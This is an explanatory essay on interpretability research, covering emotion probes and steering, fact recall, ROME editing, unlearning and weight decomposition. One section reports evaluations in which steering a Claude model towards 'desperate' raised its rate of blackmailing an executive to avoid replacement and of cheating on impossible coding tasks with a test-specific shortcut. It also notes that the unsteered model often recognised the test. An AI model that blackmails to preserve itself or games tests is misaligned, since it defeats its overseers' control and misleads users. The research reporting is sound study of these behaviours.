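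Before testing a network, researchers would ask readers who did not know the intended emotions to sort the passages. If the readers agreed on only 80% of passages, a probe that matched the labels 80% of the time would be doing as well as could be expected. The readers would also rate each passage for valence (how pleasant it felt) and arousal (how intense it felt), so that researchers could compare grief and melancholy passages with equal ratings. A network that tracked only valence and arousal would do no better than chance at telling these passages apart.

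The researchers would choose the layer and token position in advance and give the network only the passage, without asking it to name an emotion. They would train a probe on grief and melancholy alone, using around 1,200 passages for each, and test it on topics and authors absent from the training passages. They would also run the test on averaged word embeddings and on a copy of the network with random weights, since either might separate the passages by vocabulary.

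Passages by the same author resemble one another, so the number of authors matters more than the number of passages. If the researchers held back ten authors, each with equal numbers of grief and melancholy passages, a probe that was only guessing would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 50% for all ten. The test set should also include human writing that wasn't produced for the experiment, such as letters and memoirs, excluding any passages that name either emotion.

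If the probe succeeded on all of this material and clearly beat both baselines, the network would represent grief and melancholy differently, in a form that a weighted sum can separate. Adding passages about homesickness and regret would then show whether the probe detects grief itself or only the presence of something to miss. If the probe failed where readers agreed, the distinction would be either absent at that layer or present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. If it succeeded on the machine-written passages but failed on the letters and memoirs, it would have learned how language models write about the two emotions.

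## Whether models use the directions found in them

A probe could separate grief from melancholy perfectly even if the network didn't use the difference, because later layers respond to only some of the directions a probe can read. Sofroniew and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about an activity, its activation along the "blissful" vector predicted how much it would prefer that activity about equally well across layers. But adding the vector to the activations strongly affected the preference only in the middle layers.

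### What an intervention has to rule out

Steering and ablation can test whether a model uses a direction, but strong steering may put the model in a state it never enters on ordinary text. This probably happened when Qwen3-8B answered as if it were a smallpox virus. Researchers usually state steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream vector, so at strength 0.5 the added vector is half that length.

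Adding any large vector to a network's activations also disturbs the network, so a random vector of the same length is a useful comparison. It causes a similar disturbance but adds almost none of the emotion, because it is nearly perpendicular to any emotion vector.

Researchers also need to check that the output is still fluent and that a "grief" vector does more than make every reply gloomier.

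### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, like those used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and defrauding elderly people 583. These ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with readings on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with readings on the "hostile" vector.

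They then steered half of the activities at strength 0.5, adding a vector only on the words that described them. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after a 212-point rise and about 15% after a 303-point drop.

The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The better a vector's readings had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. They applied every vector at the same strength, so general disturbance would not explain why some raised the ratings and others lowered them.

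It is less clear that each of the 35 vectors had a different effect. The more pleasant a language model judged an emotion to be, the more closely its vector's readings tended to track preference (a correlation of 0.76). A single valence direction shared by all the vectors could therefore produce much of the pattern, and that direction would not distinguish grief from melancholy.

The steering was also very strong. When the model was asked to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with "blissful" at strength 0.3 made it call the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the reply talked about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

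### Desperation, calm and misbehaviour

The tests of misbehaviour used much smaller pushes, of at most 0.1. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail. In another test, the model has to write code that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat by using a formula that works only when the numbers are evenly spaced, as they are in the test lists.

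| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering along the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. With the "calm" direction, it fell from about 65% to about 10%.

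Valence alone can't explain the blackmail results, because steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. This is better evidence of specificity than the preference experiment. The rates need to be read alongside the transcripts, because a lower rate doesn't always mean better behaviour. As steering towards "angry" got stronger, the blackmail rate rose until a strength of about 0.025, then fell. At 0.1 the model was exposing the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

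When the model cheated under "desperate" steering, the transcripts contained no clear signs of emotion. This makes it less likely that the vector works only by making the model write desperate sentences, which influence what it writes next.

The drop in blackmail from 22% to 0% does not prove that the "desperate" vector causes blackmail in the unsteered model. Subtracting a vector can push the activation along it below its normal range, while ablation would only remove the activation already there. Prompts that activated "desperate" more strongly tended to produce more blackmail, but the researchers compared only six versions of the scenario.

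### How a model gets from an event to an emotion

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that models use to name an emotion. They tested ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on short accounts of real events, whose writers had each chosen one of 13 labels for how they felt. For each model, they kept only the events where its label matched the writer's, which left at least 2,700.

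Their main method was activation patching. They ran a model on two events, copied activations at the last token from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model now gave the first event's emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the whole residual stream worked only from about layer 10 onwards. Copying just the attention outputs worked best around layers 9 to 11, where the model first attended to the emotional words in the account. Probes could also read the emotion from the attention outputs of later layers, but removing those outputs hardly changed the answer.

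Replacing activations with random ones of the same length also did the most damage in the middle layers. In a control task, the model had to give the first word of each account instead of the emotion. That task depended mostly on the final layers, so the damage in the middle layers was not just a general failure to answer questions.

Tak and colleagues then tried to change the emotion indirectly. According to appraisal theory in psychology, people's emotions depend on how they judge, or appraise, a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it. The writers had rated their events on such questions, so the researchers could fit a direction for each appraisal. They removed whatever each direction shared with the others and added the remainder at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B.

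Strengthening the direction for the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. Both emotions are unpleasant, so the direction did more than change valence. The same change in early layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and in late layers it had no effect.

Researchers could use a similar direction for "someone particular is gone" to test whether a model uses the difference philosophers see between grief and melancholy. If adding it changed "melancholy" to "grief", the model would be using something closer to the meaning of the words than intensity is. However, Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals may only correlate with emotions inside the model rather than cause them.

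### Emotion circuits

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B reply to 480 short accounts of everyday events with good, neutral or bad outcomes. It replied to each in six emotional tones: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted what all six had in common. When they added the resulting directions at ten layers, without instructing the model to be emotional, 91.22% of replies on a separate test set had the intended tone, though the rate for surprise, the lowest of the six, was 67.71%.

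They also looked for the neurons and attention heads behind each direction. They ranked neurons by how much each one added along the direction:

contribution = activation × (projection of the neuron's output vector on the emotion direction)

They also removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the reading on the direction fell. They then combined the highest-ranked neurons and heads across all layers into a "circuit" for each emotion, allowing ten components for each attention or MLP sublayer. Pushing these components towards their typical values for an emotion gave the right tone in 99.65% of replies, compared with 98.96% when they asked for the emotion in the prompt.

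Removing the two or four highest-ranked neurons in each layer sharply lowered the reading on the emotion direction, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. This control is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had picked the neurons that added most along that direction, so removing them was bound to lower the reading. The tone of the replies is better evidence, because picking neurons this way did not guarantee that the tone would change.

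The results were also much weaker in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Emotion | Steering with directions | Circuit at double strength |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Sadness | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Disgust | 3.7% | 100% |
| Anger | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Fear | 0% | 40.6% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions. The circuit for sadness worked in 96% of replies to bad events but only 32% of replies to good ones, so much of its success depended on text that already suited the emotion. Removing the attention heads chosen by the method did not consistently have a larger effect than removing random ones. It lowered the emotion reading by 62 to 153 points, depending on the emotion, while removing one random head per layer lowered it by 129 points.

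A language model judged whether each reply's style matched the target emotion. A reply that sounded both sad and frightened could count as a match for either, so even a score of 99.65% is weak evidence that a circuit produces one emotion without related ones.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as baseball, into its replies to ordinary instructions. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean:

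score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the combined score 0, so a method can't score well by filling a reply with baseball terms and ignoring the question. Simple baselines outperformed the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than SAE features or LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights.

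In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the SAE results by choosing and labeling features differently. They looked for features in Gemma 2 9B that fired on posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had tagged with a particular topic. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all of them. On several of the site's forums, the selected features did about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting. On the concept score alone, most of the gap with prompting disappeared. Steering still did worse mainly on fluency and following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage".

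Their selection procedure included a measure of each feature's effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference. Features chosen only because they fired on a topic usually made the model write about that topic. This is good evidence that some directions both indicate a topic and affect the output, although it applies only to the best matches from a large dictionary, not to features in general.

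The advantage of prompting matters for controlling a model, but it is not evidence against internal representations. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a prompt presumably works by changing the activations too. *AxBench* is also a coarse test of fine distinctions. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to several replies on a topic close to the target, or even on the target itself.

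### Pathways the model does not normally use

In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that an intervention can succeed by opening a pathway that the network does not use on ordinary text. Suppose the stream has three numbers. The first and third are 1 in passages about grief and −1 in passages about melancholy, and the second is always 0. Later layers ignore the first number and calculate

score = 2·(second number) + third number

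The model writes "mourning" if the score is positive and "wistful" if it is negative. On ordinary text the second number never changes, so only the third can change which word the model writes.

A researcher now tests the direction (1, 1, 0) by changing the activation for a melancholy passage, (−1, 0, −1), so that its position along that direction matches that of the activation for a grief passage, (1, 0, 1). The result is (0, 1, −1), the score rises from −1 to 1, and the model writes "mourning". The test appears to confirm the direction, although the direction combines a number that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant, and leaves out the number that normally determines the word. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in GPT-2 models, both when the models identified who received an object and when they recalled facts.

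Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept also count as illusions under it. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, the toy example suggests that it is useful to check whether the part of a direction that affects the output varies in ordinary text.

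Emotion vectors are less exposed to this problem than directions that an algorithm selects for their effect on the output. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 0, 2), which excludes the dormant number because it has the same value in both kinds of passage. The greater concern with emotion vectors is pushing too hard, which can also trigger responses that ordinary text never triggers.

### Adding grief without melancholy

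Steering a model with a grief vector will probably add some melancholy too. If the grief and melancholy vectors each have length one and their cosine is 0.9, a push of 1 along the grief vector raises the melancholy reading by 0.9. Removing the overlap from the grief vector, as Tak and colleagues did with appraisals, gives a direction that raises the grief reading by only 0.44 for the same push and leaves the melancholy reading unchanged. To add as much grief as before, the researcher would have to push more than twice as hard, which increases the risk of damaging the text.

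Sofroniew and colleagues measured whether steering a model with the vector for one emotion also makes words for other emotions more likely. They tested 12 emotions, which did not include grief or melancholy. When they steered the model at strength 0.5 as it completed "He feels", each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other words less likely. When the model completed "I feel" as the assistant, the effects spread to related emotions. The "desperate" vector also made the words for anger, guilt, fear and nervousness more likely, and the "loving" vector did the same for happiness, pride and inspiration.

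Longer completions could also drift from the intended emotion. With the "afraid" vector, the model described someone who felt "trapped and desperate". With "sad", it described a man sitting on the floor of an empty room and mentioned no loss, so a reader could take his emotion for either grief or melancholy. These are single samples, but they show why a higher probability for the right word is not enough to establish that a vector produces the intended emotion.

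In the patching experiments, too, some of the patches that Tak and colleagues counted as failures had changed the answer to an emotion close to the intended one. A table of which emotions replaced which would show how often similar emotions were confused.

To test whether the grief and melancholy vectors have different effects, researchers could have a model continue a neutral scene, such as a woman washing a cup, while they add one of the two vectors or a random vector of the same length. Readers who did not know which vector was added would then sort the continuations by emotion. If both vectors produced the same mixture of grief and melancholy, they would only be making the text sadder in the same way, even if the grief vector made the word "grief" more likely and the melancholy vector did the same for "melancholy".

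The researchers would also need to remove the difference between the grief and melancholy vectors. While the model read a message from a recent widow, they could hold its activation at the average position along the line from melancholy to grief. If the model used that difference, its reply should still respond to her sadness but lose condolences and anything else specific to bereavement. Replies to messages about other subjects should hardly change.

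## Whether facts about the world sit in identifiable weights

Facts test what the weights contain more directly than emotion concepts do. A model that completes "Marie Curie was born in the city of" with "Warsaw" must have stored the answer. But it also stores the birthplaces of thousands of other people, perhaps in the same weights, so there may not be any weights specific to this fact.

### The argument that no belief is stored separately

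Philosophers disputed whether networks store facts in identifiable weights long before large language models existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 weights. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

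They could not find any part of the network that stored "dogs have fur". Many weights and hidden units contributed to each judgment, and each weight helped to store many statements. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new statement. However, two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same statements, which weakens this comparison.

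When we talk about beliefs, we usually assume they are more separate than this. Henry can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Inspector Clouseau might believe both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues use the term propositional modularity for the assumption that beliefs are separate states with meanings, and that one can affect what a person does while another stays inactive. They argued that nothing in their network fits this description, so if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way.

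The network also gave the correct answers that cats have legs and do not have scales, although neither statement was in its training set. The input codes for cats, dogs and fish all overlapped equally, so the network must have learned from the training statements to treat cats more like dogs than like fish. It may therefore have stored a few regularities from which the 16 statements could be derived, rather than storing each statement separately.

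### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues discussed several objections, including that a network might store each statement separately in a code that nobody has noticed. A word processor, for comparison, may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the right addresses could still erase that sentence and leave the others alone. The researchers conceded that finding such a code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

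Another objection is that a belief is the pattern of activation a statement produces. Ramsey and colleagues replied that most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas an activation pattern lasts only while the network processes the statement. A critic could identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way for one to be active while another was not.

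Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction between lasting and active beliefs. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the equivalent of that belief would lie in the weights, while a judgment the network is making now would lie in the activations. Chalmers also holds that a system can have beliefs even if its architecture isn't built around them. Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* defends ordinary talk of beliefs in a similar way, arguing that if science fails to vindicate our everyday picture of tables and chairs, it does not follow that there are none.

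In their 1994 reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel took the argument to assume that activating the units and connections that encode one representation also activates every other representation they encode. They presented a network for which they said this was false. A defender of the original argument can answer that no part of their network is both really distributed and able to act separately.

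The objection about a hidden code matters most for language models, because researchers can test it there. If they can change one fact in the weights and leave the others alone, the fact is separate in the sense that Ramsey and colleagues required, even if it is spread over millions of weights. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed tests of this kind, which check whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that follow from it, as it should, without disturbing unrelated ones.

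### How a model recalls a fact

Research on factual recall since 2022 suggests roughly the following sequence for "Marie Curie was born in the city of".

1. **Joining the name.** The tokens "Marie" and "Curie" each say little about who is meant. In the first few layers, attention brings information about "Marie" forward to the position of "Curie".
2. **Looking up the person.** MLPs in the early and middle layers respond to the combination and add information about her to the residual stream at "Curie", such as physics, radium, Poland and Warsaw. The model does this before it reaches the words "was born", because a transformer's computation at one token cannot use later tokens. It therefore has to retrieve many facts without knowing which one it will need.
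3. **Representing the question.** At the later tokens, the stream comes to represent that the text needs a city of birth.
4. **Moving the answer.** At the last token, "of", attention heads in later layers draw on the stream at "Curie" and copy over what is relevant.
5. **Choosing the word.** The last layers adjust the result, and the unembedding gives "Warsaw" the highest score.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for much of this sequence in 2023 by blocking attention between chosen positions. In 2024, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda showed that the steps are less tidy than a list suggests. Some attention heads raise the scores of many words connected with the subject, whatever the question is. Others raise the scores of many possible answers to the question, whoever the subject is. The right answer wins because it is on both lists. With invented scores, it might look like this:

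| Word | Score from "Marie Curie" | Score from "city of birth" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| radium | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Neither source of evidence would have produced "Warsaw" by itself. But if a researcher deleted half of what the name contributes, Warsaw would still lead by 4.5 to 4, so the ablation would not change the answer even though the deleted part had contributed to it.

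### Early claims to have found the facts

In 2021, Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy proposed that MLPs work as key-value memories, in which each neuron's key retrieves a value, the neuron's output vector. They asked people to look for patterns in the texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model, and people found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value promoted most was the next word in the text that activated it most strongly about 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance. A single neuron rarely determined a layer's output. In at least 68% of cases, the word that the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any of its neurons.

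Dai and colleagues then looked for neurons that store particular facts in BERT, a model with about 110 million parameters that fills in missing words. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer and kept the neurons that mattered across several wordings of the same fact. This left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

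These effects are real, but a 29% drop usually leaves most of the probability in place, so BERT cannot store the fact only in those four neurons. When Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts by editing such neurons, they succeeded about a third of the time. In 2024, Niu and colleagues showed that the same procedure for finding neurons also finds ones for grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and that editing them changes the model's grammar in much the same way. The method may therefore find neurons that promote a particular word in a particular context, whether or not the word expresses knowledge.

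### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known attempt to find and edit a fact is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov published in 2022. They first located facts with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal. In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name prevents the model from recognizing it. The third run keeps the noise but restores the activation at one layer and one token to its value from the normal run. The effect of that activation is

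effect = probability of the answer with the activation restored − probability with noise alone

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs around that point recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts at the last token of the subject, which fits the second step of the sequence above.

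ROME then edits one weight matrix W, the one that holds the output vectors of all the neurons in one of these MLPs. It treats the activations of those neurons as a key k that identifies the subject, and W·k as the value the model retrieves. To change the fact, it adds a matrix to W:

new W = W + (new value − old value)·uᵀ

The vector u is chosen so that u·k is 1 for the subject and as close to 0 as possible for other subjects. The update is called rank-one because the added matrix is a single column times a single row.

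A small example shows how this can work when facts share weights. Suppose the keys are (2, 1) for Marie Curie and (1, 1) for Pierre Curie, which overlap because of the surname. The value for Warsaw, her birthplace, is (3, 1), and the value for Paris, his, is (1, 2). One matrix stores both facts:

W = [2, −1; −1, 3]

The semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying W by (2, 1) gives (3, 1), or Warsaw, and multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 2), or Paris. Now suppose a researcher wants the model to place Marie Curie's birth in Vienna, with the value (1, 3). The right u is (1, −1), because its product with her key is 1 and its product with his key is 0. The change in value is (−2, 2), so the update is

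[2, −1; −1, 3] + [−2, 2; 2, −2] = [0, 1; 1, 1]

The new matrix gives (1, 3) for Marie and still gives (1, 2) for Pierre, so the edit changed all four weights but only one fact. A cruder edit that used Marie's key instead of u, scaled to give the same result for her, would also have shifted the output for Pierre's birthplace by 60% as much in the same direction.

This is the possibility that Ramsey and colleagues conceded would undermine their argument. No single weight in the example belongs to either fact, but the facts are separate in that a researcher can change one alone. But if a third person's key were (3, 2), the sum of the other two keys, it would always retrieve the sum of their values, so editing Marie's birthplace would also affect that person's. Each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can be fully independent in any one layer.

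In tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for nearly all edits and for 96% of paraphrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still the more likely one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. But these editing methods are often sensitive mainly to the subject and much less to the relation, so editing someone's birthplace can also alter other facts about that person. Cohen and colleagues tested thousands of edits in 2023 and found that models often failed to update the facts that followed from them. After an edit changed Marie Curie's birthplace to Vienna, a model might still say that she was born in Poland.

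### Why successful editing does not reveal where a fact is

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested this in 2023, mainly on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. Success depended heavily on which layer was edited, but some layers worked well for almost any fact. Once the researchers accounted for the choice of layer, the tracing results explained at most about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

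This is less surprising because each layer adds to the same running total, the residual stream. An edit in layer 6 can add enough "Vienna" to outweigh the "Warsaw" that layer 15 adds later, so the edit would succeed even though the original fact was still in the weights. Tracing also finds activations that carry enough information to restore the answer, rather than where the fact is stored. The weights that supplied this information may be several layers earlier.

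*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares ways of choosing which components to edit, and its results are more favourable to localisation. Some methods, such as causal tracing, choose components by their effect on the output, while others first work out a mechanism with predictable intermediate steps. Edits confined to the MLPs that look up facts about the subject held up better when the question came in a different format, were harder to undo by teaching the model the old answer again, and had fewer side effects than the baselines. This was true for facts about athletes' sports and for a general collection of facts, in several models. The result of Hase and colleagues therefore counts against causal tracing as a guide to editing, but not against every attempt to locate facts.

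### The attempt to decode the lookup

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact, rather than only which layers do it. They used a simple task in which Pythia 2.8B had to say whether each of about 1,500 athletes played basketball, baseball or American football. They narrowed the lookup to the MLPs in early layers, roughly 2 to 6, at the last token of the name. After these layers, a linear probe could identify the sport.

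The lookup is difficult to explain because it cannot be a sum of separate contributions from the two names. Suppose four invented athletes have these sports:

| | Reed | Cole |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | basketball | baseball |
| **Brian** | baseball | basketball |

Suppose also that each first name and surname has a score, and that a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball. The totals for Adam Reed and Brian Cole must be positive, so all four scores must add up to more than zero. But the totals for Adam Cole and Brian Reed must be negative, which is impossible because they use the same four scores. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step that responds to particular combinations of names, which MLP neurons can provide.

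The team expected either that some neurons would each respond to a few athletes, or that the network would join the names into a code and then look up that code. The evidence did not fit simple versions of either idea. The lookup was spread over many neurons in several layers, and the researchers could not break it down into steps a person could follow. They suggested that it may be enough to understand what the lookup produces and treat the lookup itself as a black box.

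Facts like these may also lack a more compact explanation. No rule connects a person's name to a sport, so any full explanation of how the network looks up the sport has to include something like the list of athletes. Storing such a list in as few weights as possible doesn't require giving each entry its own identifiable weights.

### Many neurons that carry related concepts

Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent related concepts, which fits the earlier work. They describe several interpretable paths leading to the answer. For Marie Curie, one path might lead through Poland and another through European cities, and "Warsaw" could remain the most likely answer after a researcher blocked either one.

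Their "John" neuron, which helps to name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, shows how facts can share parts. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = gate × signal

When the gate is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. The "John" neuron's gate opens only when its signal is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. If the output vector lowered the score of "John" by 0.5 per unit of activation, an activation of −4 would raise it by 2. A researcher who looked only at the output vector would wrongly conclude that this neuron suppresses the name.

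This neuron stores neither fact by itself. It supplies the word "John", and other weights have to make it fire in response to a question about the fourth Gospel. Removing the neuron would weaken the model's recall of both facts. Ramsey and colleagues described this kind of sharing when they wrote that any particular unit helps to encode many propositions. But their argument also required that hidden units have no comfortable interpretation of their own, and the "John" neuron has an obvious one. Facts in language models appear to be as distributed as they supposed, but people can often interpret the individual parts.

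Readable parts also let us answer the question about Inspector Clouseau for a model, by testing whether one stored fact played a part in reaching another. In the state-capital task of Arora and colleagues, a model might get from "Dallas" to "Austin" by first retrieving Texas, or it might simply associate the two cities. The effect of steering the neurons for the state is good evidence that the model used its knowledge of which state the city is in.

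### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Unlearning methods, which try to make a model lose a fact or a whole subject, provide another test of storage, because a method that really deletes something must have changed the weights that hold it. A wrong answer after unlearning is weak evidence of deletion. *Mechanistic Unlearning* notes that a slightly different prompt can often still bring out the original fact, and that people with access to the model's internals may be able to extract it.

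Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A method can do this by adding something that blocks the answer while leaving the stored knowledge unchanged. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding, since weights that override a fact can be far from the weights that store it. The weights an unlearning method changes are therefore not a reliable guide to where the knowledge was stored.

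*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that targets the stored concept more directly. It separates some of the model's parameters into parts, edits the parts that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and then reassembles the parameters. But a concept covers more than a single fact. Erasing everything about Marie Curie would remove her birthplace, but it would not show that the model stores her birthplace separately from her profession.

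### Splitting the weights into parts

The methods above start from a chosen fact or concept. Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide the weights into meaningful parts without choosing a target first. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. It searches for components, each the size of the whole set of weights, that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. In tests on toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms but was slow and sensitive to its settings.

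The two Curie facts show what such a method looks for. The matrix that stored them is the sum of two rank-one parts:

[2, −1; −1, 3] = [3, −3; 1, −1] + [−1, 2; −2, 4]

The first part turns Marie's key into Warsaw and Pierre's into zero, while the second turns Pierre's key into Paris and Marie's into zero. Each part uses all four positions in the matrix, so inspecting the weights one at a time would not reveal either fact. The matrix can also be split into its two columns, but then both parts would be needed for each person. The split by fact better meets the condition that few parts should matter on each input.

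Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in June 2025, searches for rank-one parts like these directly. For each input, it estimates the importance g of every part, from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the part by

g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential part, with g = 1, stays as it is. A part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. If this changes the model's output, the estimate of importance was wrong and training corrects it. Randomly shrinking parts is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because two unwanted parts could cancel each other out and seem harmless only when both were missing.

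This method was easier to use and worked on somewhat larger toy networks. Later in 2025, Christensen and Riggs adapted it to transformers and found parts of GPT-2 small that corresponded to golf and basketball. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model and rewrote by hand the part that predicts emotions. That edit is a useful demonstration because someone who correctly understands what some weights do should be able to change them and predict the result.

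A different approach starts from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly predictions get worse as the weights move in some direction. For a small step in that direction,

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of step)²

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire used curvature to separate memorized text from general abilities. For example, a direction in the weights that matters only for one memorized passage might have a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on all others. If the passage makes up one in 100,000 texts, the direction's average curvature is 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 2, but if it matters in half of all texts, its average is 1, a thousand times higher. Directions with low average curvature are therefore likely to hold material that the model rarely uses.

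When they removed such directions from an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, it lost about 97% of its ability to recite passages from its training data, but its logical reasoning was almost unaffected. It also got noticeably worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. It could still recall most well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries, but its accuracy on rarer ones, such as the heads of companies, fell by about 78%. Common facts may therefore be stored in weights that the model also uses for many other purposes, and rare facts in weights closer to those that store memorized text. The method can separate these kinds of material but does not locate individual facts.

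| Method | Largest language model | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based decomposition (2025) | Toy networks only | Known mechanisms |
| Stochastic decomposition (2025) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Parts for topics such as golf |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | 67 million parameters | Parts used together in predictions |
| Cao and colleagues (2026) | Single matrices from models of up to 8 billion parameters | Parts of one matrix |
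| Loss curvature (2025) | 7 billion parameters | Memorized text from general abilities |

The most detailed methods have so far worked on whole models only when those models were small. It is also unclear whether they would have the same problem as sparse autoencoders, which learn different dictionaries depending on the dictionary size and random seed. A decomposition that must reproduce the weights has less freedom than one that only reconstructs activations, but researchers still have to choose how finely to divide the weights.

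### What it could mean to localise a fact

Researchers who disagree about whether facts are localised often mean different kinds of location. The evidence is strongest for location in a range of layers. Several methods suggest that models look up information about a subject in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. But those MLPs handle many subjects, so this is a claim about where lookup happens in general, and deleting them would destroy far more than a single fact, such as a person's birthplace.

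A set of neurons is more specific, and Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a person could interpret much of it, but the set would still not be exclusive to one fact. A neuron that promotes "Warsaw" would probably also help with questions about the capital of Poland, so removing the whole set would damage those answers as well. The set would also depend on how large a change in the answer the researcher required.

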